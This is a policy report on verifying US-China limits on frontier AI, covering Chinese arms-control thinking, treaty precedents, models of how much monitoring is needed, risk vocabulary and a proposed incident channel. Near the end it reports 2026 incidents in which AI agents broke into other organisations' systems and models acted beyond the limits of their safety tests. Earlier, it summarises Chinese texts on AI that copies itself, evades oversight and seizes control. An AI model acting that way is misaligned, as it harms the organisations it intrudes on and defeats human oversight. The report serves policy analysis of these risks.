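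Premise 4 is hard to satisfy once a model exists, because a trained model is a set of files that can be copied. Under a missile treaty, a government can cut up its launchers and leave the pieces where satellites can photograph them. A model's owner can delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another elsewhere, and no inspection can prove that every copy is gone. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI draft's limit, many of them free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people using these models, so they would restrict only further training of them.

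For this reason, it is easier to check whether someone is training a new model than what people are doing with an existing one. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's files inside one data centre and monitoring that building closely. This could work for a model whose files had never left the data centre. It would also protect American companies against theft, which gives them a reason to adopt it even without a treaty.

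### Time to respond to a breach

Premise 5 requires the injured country to find out in time to respond. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns much of what it needs from the leader and this help fades as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a secret project becomes faster the later it starts. Two years into a pause, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

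The shorter that period becomes, the more monitoring the leader needs. In Gan's main example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the gain from cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Gan's figures depend on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but any pause during which computing power kept growing would face the same basic problem. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting its Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

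Even a country that discovers a violation promptly must decide how to respond. Its threat to resume the race is credible because it would want to race anyway, but racing would bring back the danger that the agreement was supposed to remove. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, then possibly disrupting the offender's AI development. Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that threats against data centres could lead to war, especially if one side wrongly believed that the other had begun a forbidden training run.

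Governments can also leave an agreement by accusing the other side of breaking it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. Before the successor treaty, New START, expired, Russia suspended its participation, alleging that the United States had not complied. If this happened during an AI pause, the side that left could resume training with more chips than it had when it stopped.

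### Western alternatives to binding limits

Many Western specialists would not begin with a treaty. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also exchange information about new threats and ways to test for them. Sheehan would share a method even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

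Sheehan wants talks to build confidence in the other side's understanding of AI risks, and treats trust in its intentions as unrealistic and unnecessary. American officials could not simply trust a Chinese promise to test for a danger, but detailed discussion would often show whether the Chinese had thought seriously about it. This approach needs no inspectors, and it works best where a country benefits from its own precautions, such as preventing its models from helping terrorists. It helps much less where a precaution would slow a country down and let its rival get ahead, which is the problem that arms control tries to solve. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

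*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) applies Sheehan's framework to a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. It proposes that technical experts exchange methods without negotiating and that chip controls stay out of the talks. It cites the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model because each government already had its own reasons for the policy.

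MacCarthy and Schonander think two other American specialists hope for too much at this stage. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the two governments could agree on red lines for matters such as cyber operations and model theft.

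Confidence-building measures have a longer history. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* applies this tradition to AI, with a design that borrows from U.S.-China military talks on safety at sea and includes consultation after an incident. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked it. A hotline could help then, even if neither country had accepted any limit on its AI, but only if the other side answered truthfully.

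Some specialists see these measures as preparation for arms control. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures for later. The MIRI draft's timetable begins with confidence-building, and MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines might eventually follow, but they want a minimum of trust first. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder as chips spread and models improve. A slow start would therefore be riskier than it was with missiles, because missiles did not become easier to build in secret during negotiations.

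## Trust, transparency and verification in Chinese arms control

Many Chinese arms-control experts think intrusive checks make sense only between states that already trust each other politically, and that a weaker state should disclose its intentions rather than its capabilities. This is a stronger view than that of Western specialists who want confidence-building before binding limits, which is mostly a judgement about timing. The Chinese government has said much the same as the Chinese experts since the 1990s, but it has also let foreign inspectors into Chinese factories hundreds of times, so its conduct has not always matched its stated position.

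### The case for trust first

*Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016) collects essays by Chinese experts. Its editors are Li Bin, a Tsinghua University physicist who joined China's delegation to the nuclear test-ban negotiations in 1996, and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment (not the philosopher Zhao Tingyang). Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who now teaches at Tsinghua, wrote the chapter on transparency.

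Wu traces the Chinese position to holism, the habit of settling the largest question first. In this view, trust between two countries is the strategic question, and disclosure of weapons is an operational detail that will resolve itself or stop mattering once the countries trust each other. Western negotiators start with the details and hope that many small disclosures will build trust. Wu argues that starting with trust can prevent any progress while the main dispute lasts, but that starting with details may leave the dispute unaddressed or even entrench it.

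His best evidence is a series of visits between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s. Americans saw China's test sites and almost every site where it researched and developed nuclear weapons. According to Wu, China knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers and let them in because relations were good. In 1999 the Cox Report, from a congressional inquiry, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Beijing called the charge groundless, the visits stopped, and later American attempts to revive them failed.

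The episode fits the theory, but trust was not the only thing that changed. For much of the 1980s China and the United States were nearly allies against the Soviet Union, so China also had a strategic reason to let Washington see that its weapons worked. That reason was gone by 1999 because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

Most of the Chinese scholars Wu surveys also rank intentions above capabilities. They point out that Washington does not worry about British nuclear weapons, an argument close to Qin Yaqing's. In their view, China is already the most open nuclear power about its intentions, because it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Wu also reports the usual Western answer, that armed forces take years to change, whereas a government can change its intentions quickly or lie about them.

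### What a weaker state can afford to disclose

The claim that weak states should disclose less has a military rationale. The United States and Russia have so many weapons that each can tell the other how many it has and where they are. Britain and France have far fewer, but can publish numbers because they keep submarines hidden at sea. When Wu wrote his chapter, China had a small arsenal, missiles that were usually not on alert, and noisy submarines. It could not be sure of striking back after an attack, so it relied on keeping its enemies unsure whether they could destroy its whole arsenal. Disclosing exactly how many weapons it had and where they were would have helped an enemy plan such an attack.

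China keeps more secret than this argument justifies. Wu thought that China could safely reveal the rough size of its arsenal, and he recommended publishing an upper limit of 300 or 500 warheads. He attributed some of the remaining secrecy to inertia. For example, the headquarters of China's missile force did not appear on any map, although senior American officials had visited it.

Other Chinese experts have argued for more openness. In Wu's survey, Yang Chengjun treats excessive secrecy as a sign of poor confidence, and Fan Jishe suggests a white paper on nuclear policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *China and NPR* (2010) had already reported disagreement among Chinese experts about the purpose of transparency. Some writers suspect that US demands for transparency are a trap. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng argue that the United States gains most when a rival rejects these demands, because it can then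 discredit the rival and justify containing it.

Li Bin also describes a fear of falling behind. He writes that American analysts tend to look for an enemy with the capability and intention to do harm, while Chinese analysts look for dangerous situations. One of the worst is a rival mastering a military technology that China does not understand. China therefore learned how to build a neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation, and then chose not to deploy it. A state with this fear will resist limits on research more strongly than limits on deployment or use.

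*Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) puts less weight on philosophy and more on China's history as the weaker side. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to bring China into a partial test ban before it had tested a bomb. Chinese leaders concluded that the superpowers would finish their own tests and then restrict everybody else's. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese analysts today similarly suspect that American arms-control offers are a way to lock in nuclear superiority.

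Wu's two explanations for China's secrecy lead to different predictions. If the cause is weakness, China should disclose more as it grows stronger, whereas if it is distrust, China should disclose less as relations worsen. Over the past decade, China has grown stronger while its relations with Washington have deteriorated. Wu cites estimates that the arsenal grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and that China was building 320 missile silos. China has shown new missiles in parades, but it has published no warhead total and stopped filing its voluntary annual reports on civilian plutonium after the one for 2016. This favours distrust as the explanation. Wu could answer that China is still too weak to disclose more, because its nuclear establishment doubts that its forces would survive improved American weapons and missile defences. But if China alone decides when it is strong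 enough, other governments cannot plan for when it will disclose more.

### The white paper of November 2025

The government's latest full statement is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office. It treats nuclear transparency as voluntary and dependent on each country's circumstances, and gives priority to "transparency in intentions and policies". It calls the no-first-use policy the most practical form of transparency, and its nuclear chapter does not state how many warheads China has. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used more generous wording in an April 2026 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, claiming "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security", but the national security condition leaves Beijing to decide how much to disclose.

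The white paper supports verification in some cases. Beijing wants the countries with the largest arsenals to cut them in a verifiable and legally binding way. It also supports an internationally verifiable ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and a protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, a measure Washington refused to accept in 2001. These positions require little of China at present, because other countries would make the cuts and negotiations on the other two proposals have been stuck for decades.

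China was less accommodating when a limit might have applied sooner. *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack 2022) reports that at the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China opposed both greater nuclear transparency and a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons.

The paper's passages on AI cover only military uses. Beijing wants humans to keep control of weapons systems and bear final responsibility for them. It also calls for quality control, procedures for responding to risks, and measures against proliferation. It says China will not enter an AI arms race, and asks for a governance framework open to all countries, with discussions under the United Nations. The passages say that military AI should help build trust among countries, but they neither propose that countries check one another's systems nor explain how a country could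 show that it had kept its own under human control.

### What China has accepted, promised and refused

China's conduct varies with the kind of check and with who carries it out.

| Case | Dates | Checks | Multilateral | Reciprocal | Equal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | in force 1997 | routine inspections of declared sites | yes | yes | yes |
| Nuclear test ban | signed 1996, not in force | monitoring stations now; on-site inspections after entry into force | yes | yes | yes, but after unequal testing |
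| Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | signed 1998, in force 2002 | reports, mainly on nuclear dealings with non-nuclear states | yes | no, each state deals with the agency | no, nuclear powers set narrower terms |
| Border troop limits | signed 1997 | data exchange and inspections | five states | yes | yes |
| No-first-use pledge | 1964 | none | no | no, apart from a 1994 declaration with Russia | not applicable |
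| Space-weapons treaty | drafts of 2008 and 2014 | none | proposed | proposed | proposed |
| US-Russia-China nuclear talks | proposed 2019, refused | not settled | three states | proposed | disputed |
| US-China arms-control talks | held 2023, suspended 2024 | none | no | yes | yes |

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are the strongest evidence that China can tolerate foreign inspectors. By the end of 2024 it had received 701, or about 25 a year, including 508 at civilian industrial plants. China's State Council Information Office says that no other member has received more. This is partly because China has a large chemical industry and the most declared plants. The inspections still show that Chinese companies and officials can accept frequent visits under rules that apply to every member. However, inspectors normally go to sites that the host has declared. The convention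 also allows "challenge" inspections of suspected secret sites at short notice, but no member has ever requested one, so it is unknown whether China would accept one.

China reacted very differently to an inspection outside any treaty. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of pressure, Chinese and Saudi inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port with American advisers present and found none of the chemicals. The United States did not apologise. A rival had chosen the ship using secret intelligence, and China had no comparable right to stop American ships.

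The same issue came up in the test-ban negotiations, which ended in 1996. China wanted the evidence for on-site inspections to come from an international network of sensors, and objected to using national intelligence because the United States had far more of it. China also wanted each inspection to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, while the United States wanted a lower threshold. The negotiators settled on 30 votes and allowed countries to submit their own technical evidence, but not evidence from spying. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but China has continued to set up monitoring stations for it. The most recent to be certified, in Kunming in August 2025, detects the low-frequency sound of explosions.

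China's caution during negotiations did not predict its later behaviour. Li and Zhao include Wu's observation that China and the United States swapped positions on inspections under both treaties. The United States had pressed for strong inspections, but when Congress approved the chemical convention, it let the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples abroad for analysis. Wu writes that Chinese officials and companies came to welcome inspectors. The inspection record supports the general point, though "welcome" may overstate it.

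China was the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an IAEA Additional Protocol into force, but this is limited evidence that it would accept verification on equal terms. In states without nuclear weapons, such a protocol helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work. China's version mainly requires it to report its nuclear dealings with those states, and does not open Chinese weapons sites to inspection. All five powers have some version of this privilege, so China was accepting unequal verification that favoured it.

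The closest thing to a mutual limit on Chinese forces is a 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. It caps troops within 100 kilometres of China's border with the other four and allows inspections to verify compliance. The neighbours signed it after several years of improving relations and progress in settling their borders, which broadly fits trust-first theory. They also all wanted to move troops and money elsewhere after the Cold War.

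No-first-use and the space treaty both rely on states keeping their promises. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and it has never withdrawn the pledge. Outsiders cannot verify that China intends to keep it, but they can check whether China's forces are consistent with it. For example, missiles kept without warheads attached are hard to use in a surprise attack. China's recent work on silos, early warning and rapid response makes the pledge less reassuring, although a country that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would build the same things.

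China and Russia left verification out of their draft treaty on space weapons, arguing that it was technically difficult and that negotiators could add it later. The draft would also have let countries build and keep ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites. China had tested such a missile in January 2007, a year before it presented the first draft. In this case, weak verification suited China, which wanted to constrain American projects in orbit while protecting its own weapon.

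### Refusals and suspensions

In April 2019 Trump proposed three-way nuclear arms control to Liu He, the Chinese vice premier, who was in Washington for trade talks. China refused because its arsenal was so much smaller, Wu writes in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*. By outside estimates, China had about 320 warheads in 2020, against some 3,800 in the American military stockpile. A common ceiling would have either preserved that gap or allowed China to build many more weapons. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said in July 2020 that China would gladly join if the United States came down to its level.

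Tong Zhao, interviewed in The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020), said Washington worried about how far China's nuclear build-up would go because China was modernising its arsenal faster than the other major nuclear powers and its programmes were opaque. China's secrecy was therefore one cause of the American pressure that Beijing resisted. American officials also applied that pressure clumsily when they put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs before a meeting with Russia in Vienna in June 2020. Wu thinks such tactics reinforced Beijing's belief that arms control is a political weapon.

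China did not refuse all talks. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) disputes the common claim that China is simply uninterested in arms control, and finds some progress under Barack Obama but no breakthrough. But China has never negotiated bilateral limits on nuclear weapons with a rival, as the Soviet Union did, and Asia Times notes that no binding arrangement exists for verifying China's nuclear forces.

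On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first arms-control consultations in almost five years. On 17 July 2024, China suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The Diplomat (2011) had warned that disputes over Taiwan and other matters could derail nuclear talks. The suspension is good evidence that Beijing links arms control to its wider relationship with Washington, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* lists among China's standing policies. It is weaker evidence for the theory that trust shapes interests, since a government that cared nothing for trust might still suspend talks to punish arms sales.

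Two kinds of contact survived. In September 2024 China notified other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. That November, Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both steps were useful, but neither gave outsiders any access.

### Johnston's study of China in security institutions

*Social States* (2008), by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, examines whether years of participation can change what China wants, using evidence from 1980 to 2000. Johnston looked for cases in which China became more cooperative although rewards and threats were too weak to explain the change. He then traced three ways in which belonging to a group might have made China more cooperative.

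The simplest of Johnston's three processes was mimicking, or copying other members in order to function among them. After China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980, it trained specialists, created new offices and learned to write the same kinds of working papers as other members. The second was social influence, in which a government seeks other members' approval and avoids their disapproval. Johnston's main case is the test ban, which China signed despite its costs, partly because it did not want to be seen as the country that had wrecked a popular treaty. The third was persuasion, a change of belief. Johnston found signs of it among Chinese diplomats who attended the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security meeting founded in 1994. They arrived wary of multilateral talks and gradually began to defend them.

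Johnston's argument depends on the test-ban treaty having been a sacrifice for China. Wu's figures support this, since the United States had conducted 1,050 tests and China 45, and the treaty froze that difference. But China finished a series of tests on 29 July 1996, less than two months before it signed. The most obvious objection is therefore that China gave up testing once it had what it most needed, as Chinese writers say the superpowers do.

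Other scholars explain similar changes by pressure or interest. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), credits American diplomacy with a large part in moving China toward stricter controls on nuclear and missile technology exports. Fan Jishe, in his chapter for Li and Zhao, describes China's non-proliferation policy as a balance of security, economic and other national interests. Johnston set aside cases in which material pressure was strong, so he could show that social processes sometimes matter but not how much they matter when the stakes are highest.

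The most important finding for trust-first theory is that some diplomats were persuaded to change their views. It also has the narrowest base, since those diplomats were few and did not command the armed forces. Tong Zhao (2020) writes that arms-control experts in China are scattered and have little voice, so even a symbolic endorsement from Xi would do more than they can to start a debate. On AI, Xi has already given that endorsement by agreeing to a dialogue, but it is not yet clear whether officials beneath him will use it to argue for anything more than talks.

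### Two ways a relationship could replace inspections

The arms-control game can show how much a relationship between the two countries would have to contribute to mutual restraint. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without a relationship, the chance of detecting a cheat, *p*, had to be at least 0.5 for cheating to offer no advantage.

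Suppose first that a country caught cheating also loses something worth *L* in the wider relationship, such as trade, investment or help with another dispute. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *L*), or 5 − (4 + *L*)*p*. Restraint is worth 3, so it pays when

*p* ≥ 2/(4 + *L*).

If *L* is 4, a detection chance of 0.25 is enough. A good relationship could therefore make up for rather poor monitoring but not replace it altogether, because a country certain of escaping detection has no reason to fear losing *L*.

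China's practice of linking issues creates *L*, but *L* shrinks when relations are already bad. If the two countries have cut trade and cancelled visits because of Taiwan, a country that cheats has little left to lose. *L* then falls toward zero and the required chance of detection returns to 0.5, so monitoring that was good enough in a calm year would not be enough during a crisis.

False accusations also become more damaging. Suppose an innocent country faces a false alarm with probability *q*, and the alarm starts a race and destroys the relationship. Restraint is then worth 3 − (2 + *L*)*q*. If *L* is 4, an agreement is worse than an open race when *q* is above one-third. The search of the *Yinhe* gives Chinese officials a reason to take this risk seriously, and helps explain why they want international data rather than a rival's intelligence to trigger an inspection.

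In the second version, the countries care about each other. Let each give the other's payoff a weight *w*, where 0 means indifference and 1 means that it values the other's gains as much as its own. Mutual restraint is worth 3 + 3*w*. Undetected cheating is worth 5, since the victim gets 0. Restraint pays without any detection at all when

3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, or *w* ≥ 2/3.

This is close to what Qin means by trust that does not rest on incentives. Two military rivals would find this condition very hard to meet. A weaker attachment would still help, because it lowers the chance of detection needed. That chance, *p*, must be at least (2 − 3*w*)/(4 − *w*), which is about 0.27 if *w* is one-third.

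It is hard to find out what a country's *w* is. A country with *w* at two-thirds would keep its restraint even against a rival that raced, because it would value the rival's 5 so highly. Any rival would like to face such a country, and would gain by pretending to be one until it cheated. Friendly speeches are therefore poor evidence of a high *w*, and better evidence would be an act that hurt the country and brought it no advantage, such as volunteering news of a serious accident that nobody else could have discovered.

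The Chinese record has much evidence for *L* and very little for *w*. China suspends cooperation when relations sour, and Johnston's account of the test ban suggests that it will make some sacrifices to keep its standing with many countries at once. That standing is also a form of *L*, and a quarrel with Washington would not destroy it. Even the laboratory visits, the best candidate for real trust, began when China and the United States both feared Moscow, though they continued for some years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

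### Which AI checks the record makes plausible

Notifications have the best precedents. China has signed an agreement with Russia on announcing missile launches, and has told other countries about some launches though no agreement required it to. It could similarly announce that a very large training run was about to begin, without revealing how the model worked. Unless somebody could check the announcement, this would be a confidence-building measure rather than verification.

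China could plausibly accept routine inspections of declared civilian data centres if an international body carried them out under the same rules for every member. It has accepted many inspections on these terms under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This precedent applies better to ordinary commercial data centres than to the leading laboratories, where inspectors might learn something of military value. A network of shared sensors would also fit Chinese preferences if China could see all the data and vote on how to respond to an alarm. Both arrangements would probably take years to negotiate, and the test ban negotiations suggest that Chinese diplomats would fight hardest over who could order an inspection and on what evidence.

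China should find limits on using AI easier to accept than limits on training it. Chinese experts have long preferred to restrict the use of nuclear weapons before cutting their number, and Li Bin's account of technical lagging explains why giving up research would seem dangerous to China. The 2024 statement on human control is also a limit on use. A ceiling on training would stop China from learning what the next generation of models can do, and while American companies are ahead, it would look to Beijing much like the test ban. This is a problem for Western proposals because use is far harder to verify than training.

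American inspections of Chinese laboratories have little support in the record, even on reciprocal terms. The laboratory visits of the 1980s and 1990s are a partial precedent, but they depended on invitations, which China later withdrew. Checks prompted by American intelligence or Chinese whistleblowers are even less plausible.

China's case for hiding its weapons does not automatically apply to data centres, which are large and mostly commercial and do not need to survive a nuclear attack. It would apply if an agreement made them targets, as under the AI Futures Project's plan, in which countries would back a pause by threatening to destroy each other's computing power. A country that expected such an attack would have the same reason to conceal its chips as its missiles, and a full register of the chips' locations would become much harder to obtain.

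China is asking for more access to AI models than the United States is. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a system's safety without access to it, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. The request is consistent with the principle that stronger countries should disclose more. If the two governments ever agree to test each other's models, American companies may find the inspections harder to accept than Chinese companies do.

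## Shared risk: which dangers count and who bears the cost

American and Chinese officials could agree to test AI models together and still look for different dangers. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking specialists usually distinguish. Safety mostly concerns accidents and systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, while security concerns deliberate attacks. Chinese speakers use *anquan* for both food safety and national security, and rely on context to show which sense they mean.

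The phrase *rengong zhineng anquan* ("AI *anquan*") is often ambiguous even in context. It could refer to a system that escapes human control, a thief who copies a model, or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on *rengong zhineng anquan*, and its English version used "AI safety and security", according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media.

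Since 2014 Xi has promoted a broad view of national security that includes the economy, culture and technology, and puts political security, above all the Party's hold on power, at its foundation. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Party and the regime as well as to international security. American vocabulary is unstable too. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

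### Loss of control in Chinese texts

China's standards committee for cybersecurity published the fullest official list of dangers, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, in September 2024. The *Framework* places loss of control last in a group of ethical risks, after discrimination, a widening "intelligence divide" and disruption of the traditional social order. It describes a future system that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. Elsewhere it lists illegal content, help with making weapons, and dependence on a global supply chain that other countries could cut off through export restrictions.

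American chip controls therefore belong on the same list as rogue AI, though most Western specialists would treat them as trade or security policy. The committee has a point, since a hospital that relies on an AI system is in danger if a foreign government can stop the supply of parts. But Washington could not endorse the whole list without accepting that its own export controls are a hazard.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, makes loss of control more prominent by adding its prevention to the framework's guiding principles. It also proposes grading risks by how capable a system is and by where and how widely people use it. Grading by capability brings the framework closer to Western thinking about frontier AI. Both versions are guidance, and the framework itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore them.

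Before launching a chatbot, a Chinese company must pass tests that put political risks first. A national standard that regulators released in March 2025 lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least monthly. The China Media Project found that sample questions co-written by one of the bodies behind the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

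China's leadership has since given loss of control more attention. Xi spoke in July 2026 of the need to prevent it. In November an essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay signals to Party officials that they can take the subject seriously, but it places no duty on developers.

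Chinese officials also fear too little development, a danger that Western lists of AI risks seldom include. In their view, a safety rule that slows Chinese AI could reduce one danger while increasing another. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up.

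### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) puts safety first in its English name, but its Chinese name translates literally as "AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its founders launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes.

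*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the institute as a coalition rather than a new agency. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Tsinghua University is at its centre. Its members also include a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry, which may be there to argue for economic growth.

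CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it showed few signs of testing models itself, though some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, were testing them. They think many of its experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed it mostly to gain a voice in international discussions. Even so, the government accepted a body that works outside the United Nations, its preferred forum, and gave a platform to people who had been warning about AI for years.

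### Are the two countries' fears converging?

Sheehan argued in 2024 that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly. Concern about catastrophic risks had spread from a few scientists to policy advisers, and that July the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. On this view, officials can extend the ambiguous term *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", to dangers that worry specialists abroad. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, saw the December 2024 pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries.

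The China Media Project replied in 2025 that the resemblance comes partly from translation. Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge had also contributed to the standard that puts core socialist values first. For those companies, "red-teaming", or attacking a model to find its faults, includes checking whether it contradicts the government's position on Taiwan. The project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek praised government policy and named no programmes, while Alibaba's Qwen recommended some but also praised the policy.

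One question to three chatbots is a small test, though its results fit the written standard. The evidence shows that Chinese regulators give priority to political control, but not that they are indifferent to losing control of AI. A government preoccupied with control has an obvious reason to fear a machine that nobody can command. A larger difficulty is that a report that a Chinese model has "passed its safety tests" may tell an American official mainly that the model avoids forbidden topics.

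Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make a more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy under discussion. Two of the researchers then graded how far the countries agreed on each risk or policy, and resolved differences in their grades by discussion.

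| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | privacy | risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

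The Chinese and American texts agree most on ordinary product quality. They agree little on disclosure and on controls over the inputs to AI, both of which Western verification proposals rely on. Loss of control falls under dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese texts about AI that copies itself or evades oversight, but the American texts discuss it far more.

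Even where there is "moderate" agreement, China and the United States can differ in practice. A Chinese government think tank tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but at first classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already do. A chatbot could pass a content test by refusing every direct question about a poison, yet still help a chemist through a series of innocent-looking steps. A Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but its drafters removed the reference from a later version.

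The study partly compares Chinese firms with American officials, because companies supplied 48 percent of the Chinese passages while the executive branch supplied 85 percent of the American ones. Many of the American passages came from a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The documents also predate the Chinese framework, the company pledge and CnAISDA. A new comparison might well find that Beijing now discusses loss of control more and Washington less.

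### Warning each other: the incident channel

Two governments that fear the same event can share the risk by warning each other when it happens, sharing the means of preventing it, or dividing the burden of restraint. So far the United States and China have agreed only to set up a way to warn each other.

The United States proposed the incident channel in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the channel was meant to cover incidents serious enough to count as national security events. China did not respond publicly until it agreed to a channel at the summit days later. By mid-November, the two sides had still not settled who would staff it, how serious an incident had to be to qualify, or whether the side notified had to respond. Bessent had promised only that either side could notify the other swiftly.

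Several incidents in the summer of 2026 can be used to test a threshold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* adds that models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. None of these incidents is known to have damaged the other country's government systems, so a threshold based on harm to national security might have excluded them all. A threshold based on AI systems entering outside computers without permission would have included each break-in, giving the two governments several warnings before anything worse happened.

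The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which complicates the choice of which dangers to include. Beijing could regard an American chatbot that spreads criticism of the Party as a serious AI incident, while Washington would see a complaint about it as censorship. A short list of technical events, such as unauthorised access or model theft, would avoid this dispute.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a more precise model because it set a threshold for notification and a duty to act. Each country had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. An AI version might require the country where a system originated to shut it down if possible, and to give the other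 side enough technical detail to block it.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages around the clock in a fixed format. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks negotiating such a format for AI could force the American and Chinese governments to settle practical questions they have avoided. But the centres handle notices about government-owned weapons, whereas private companies run frontier AI. American oversight of these companies is light, and some of the summer's break-ins became public only because the companies reported them.

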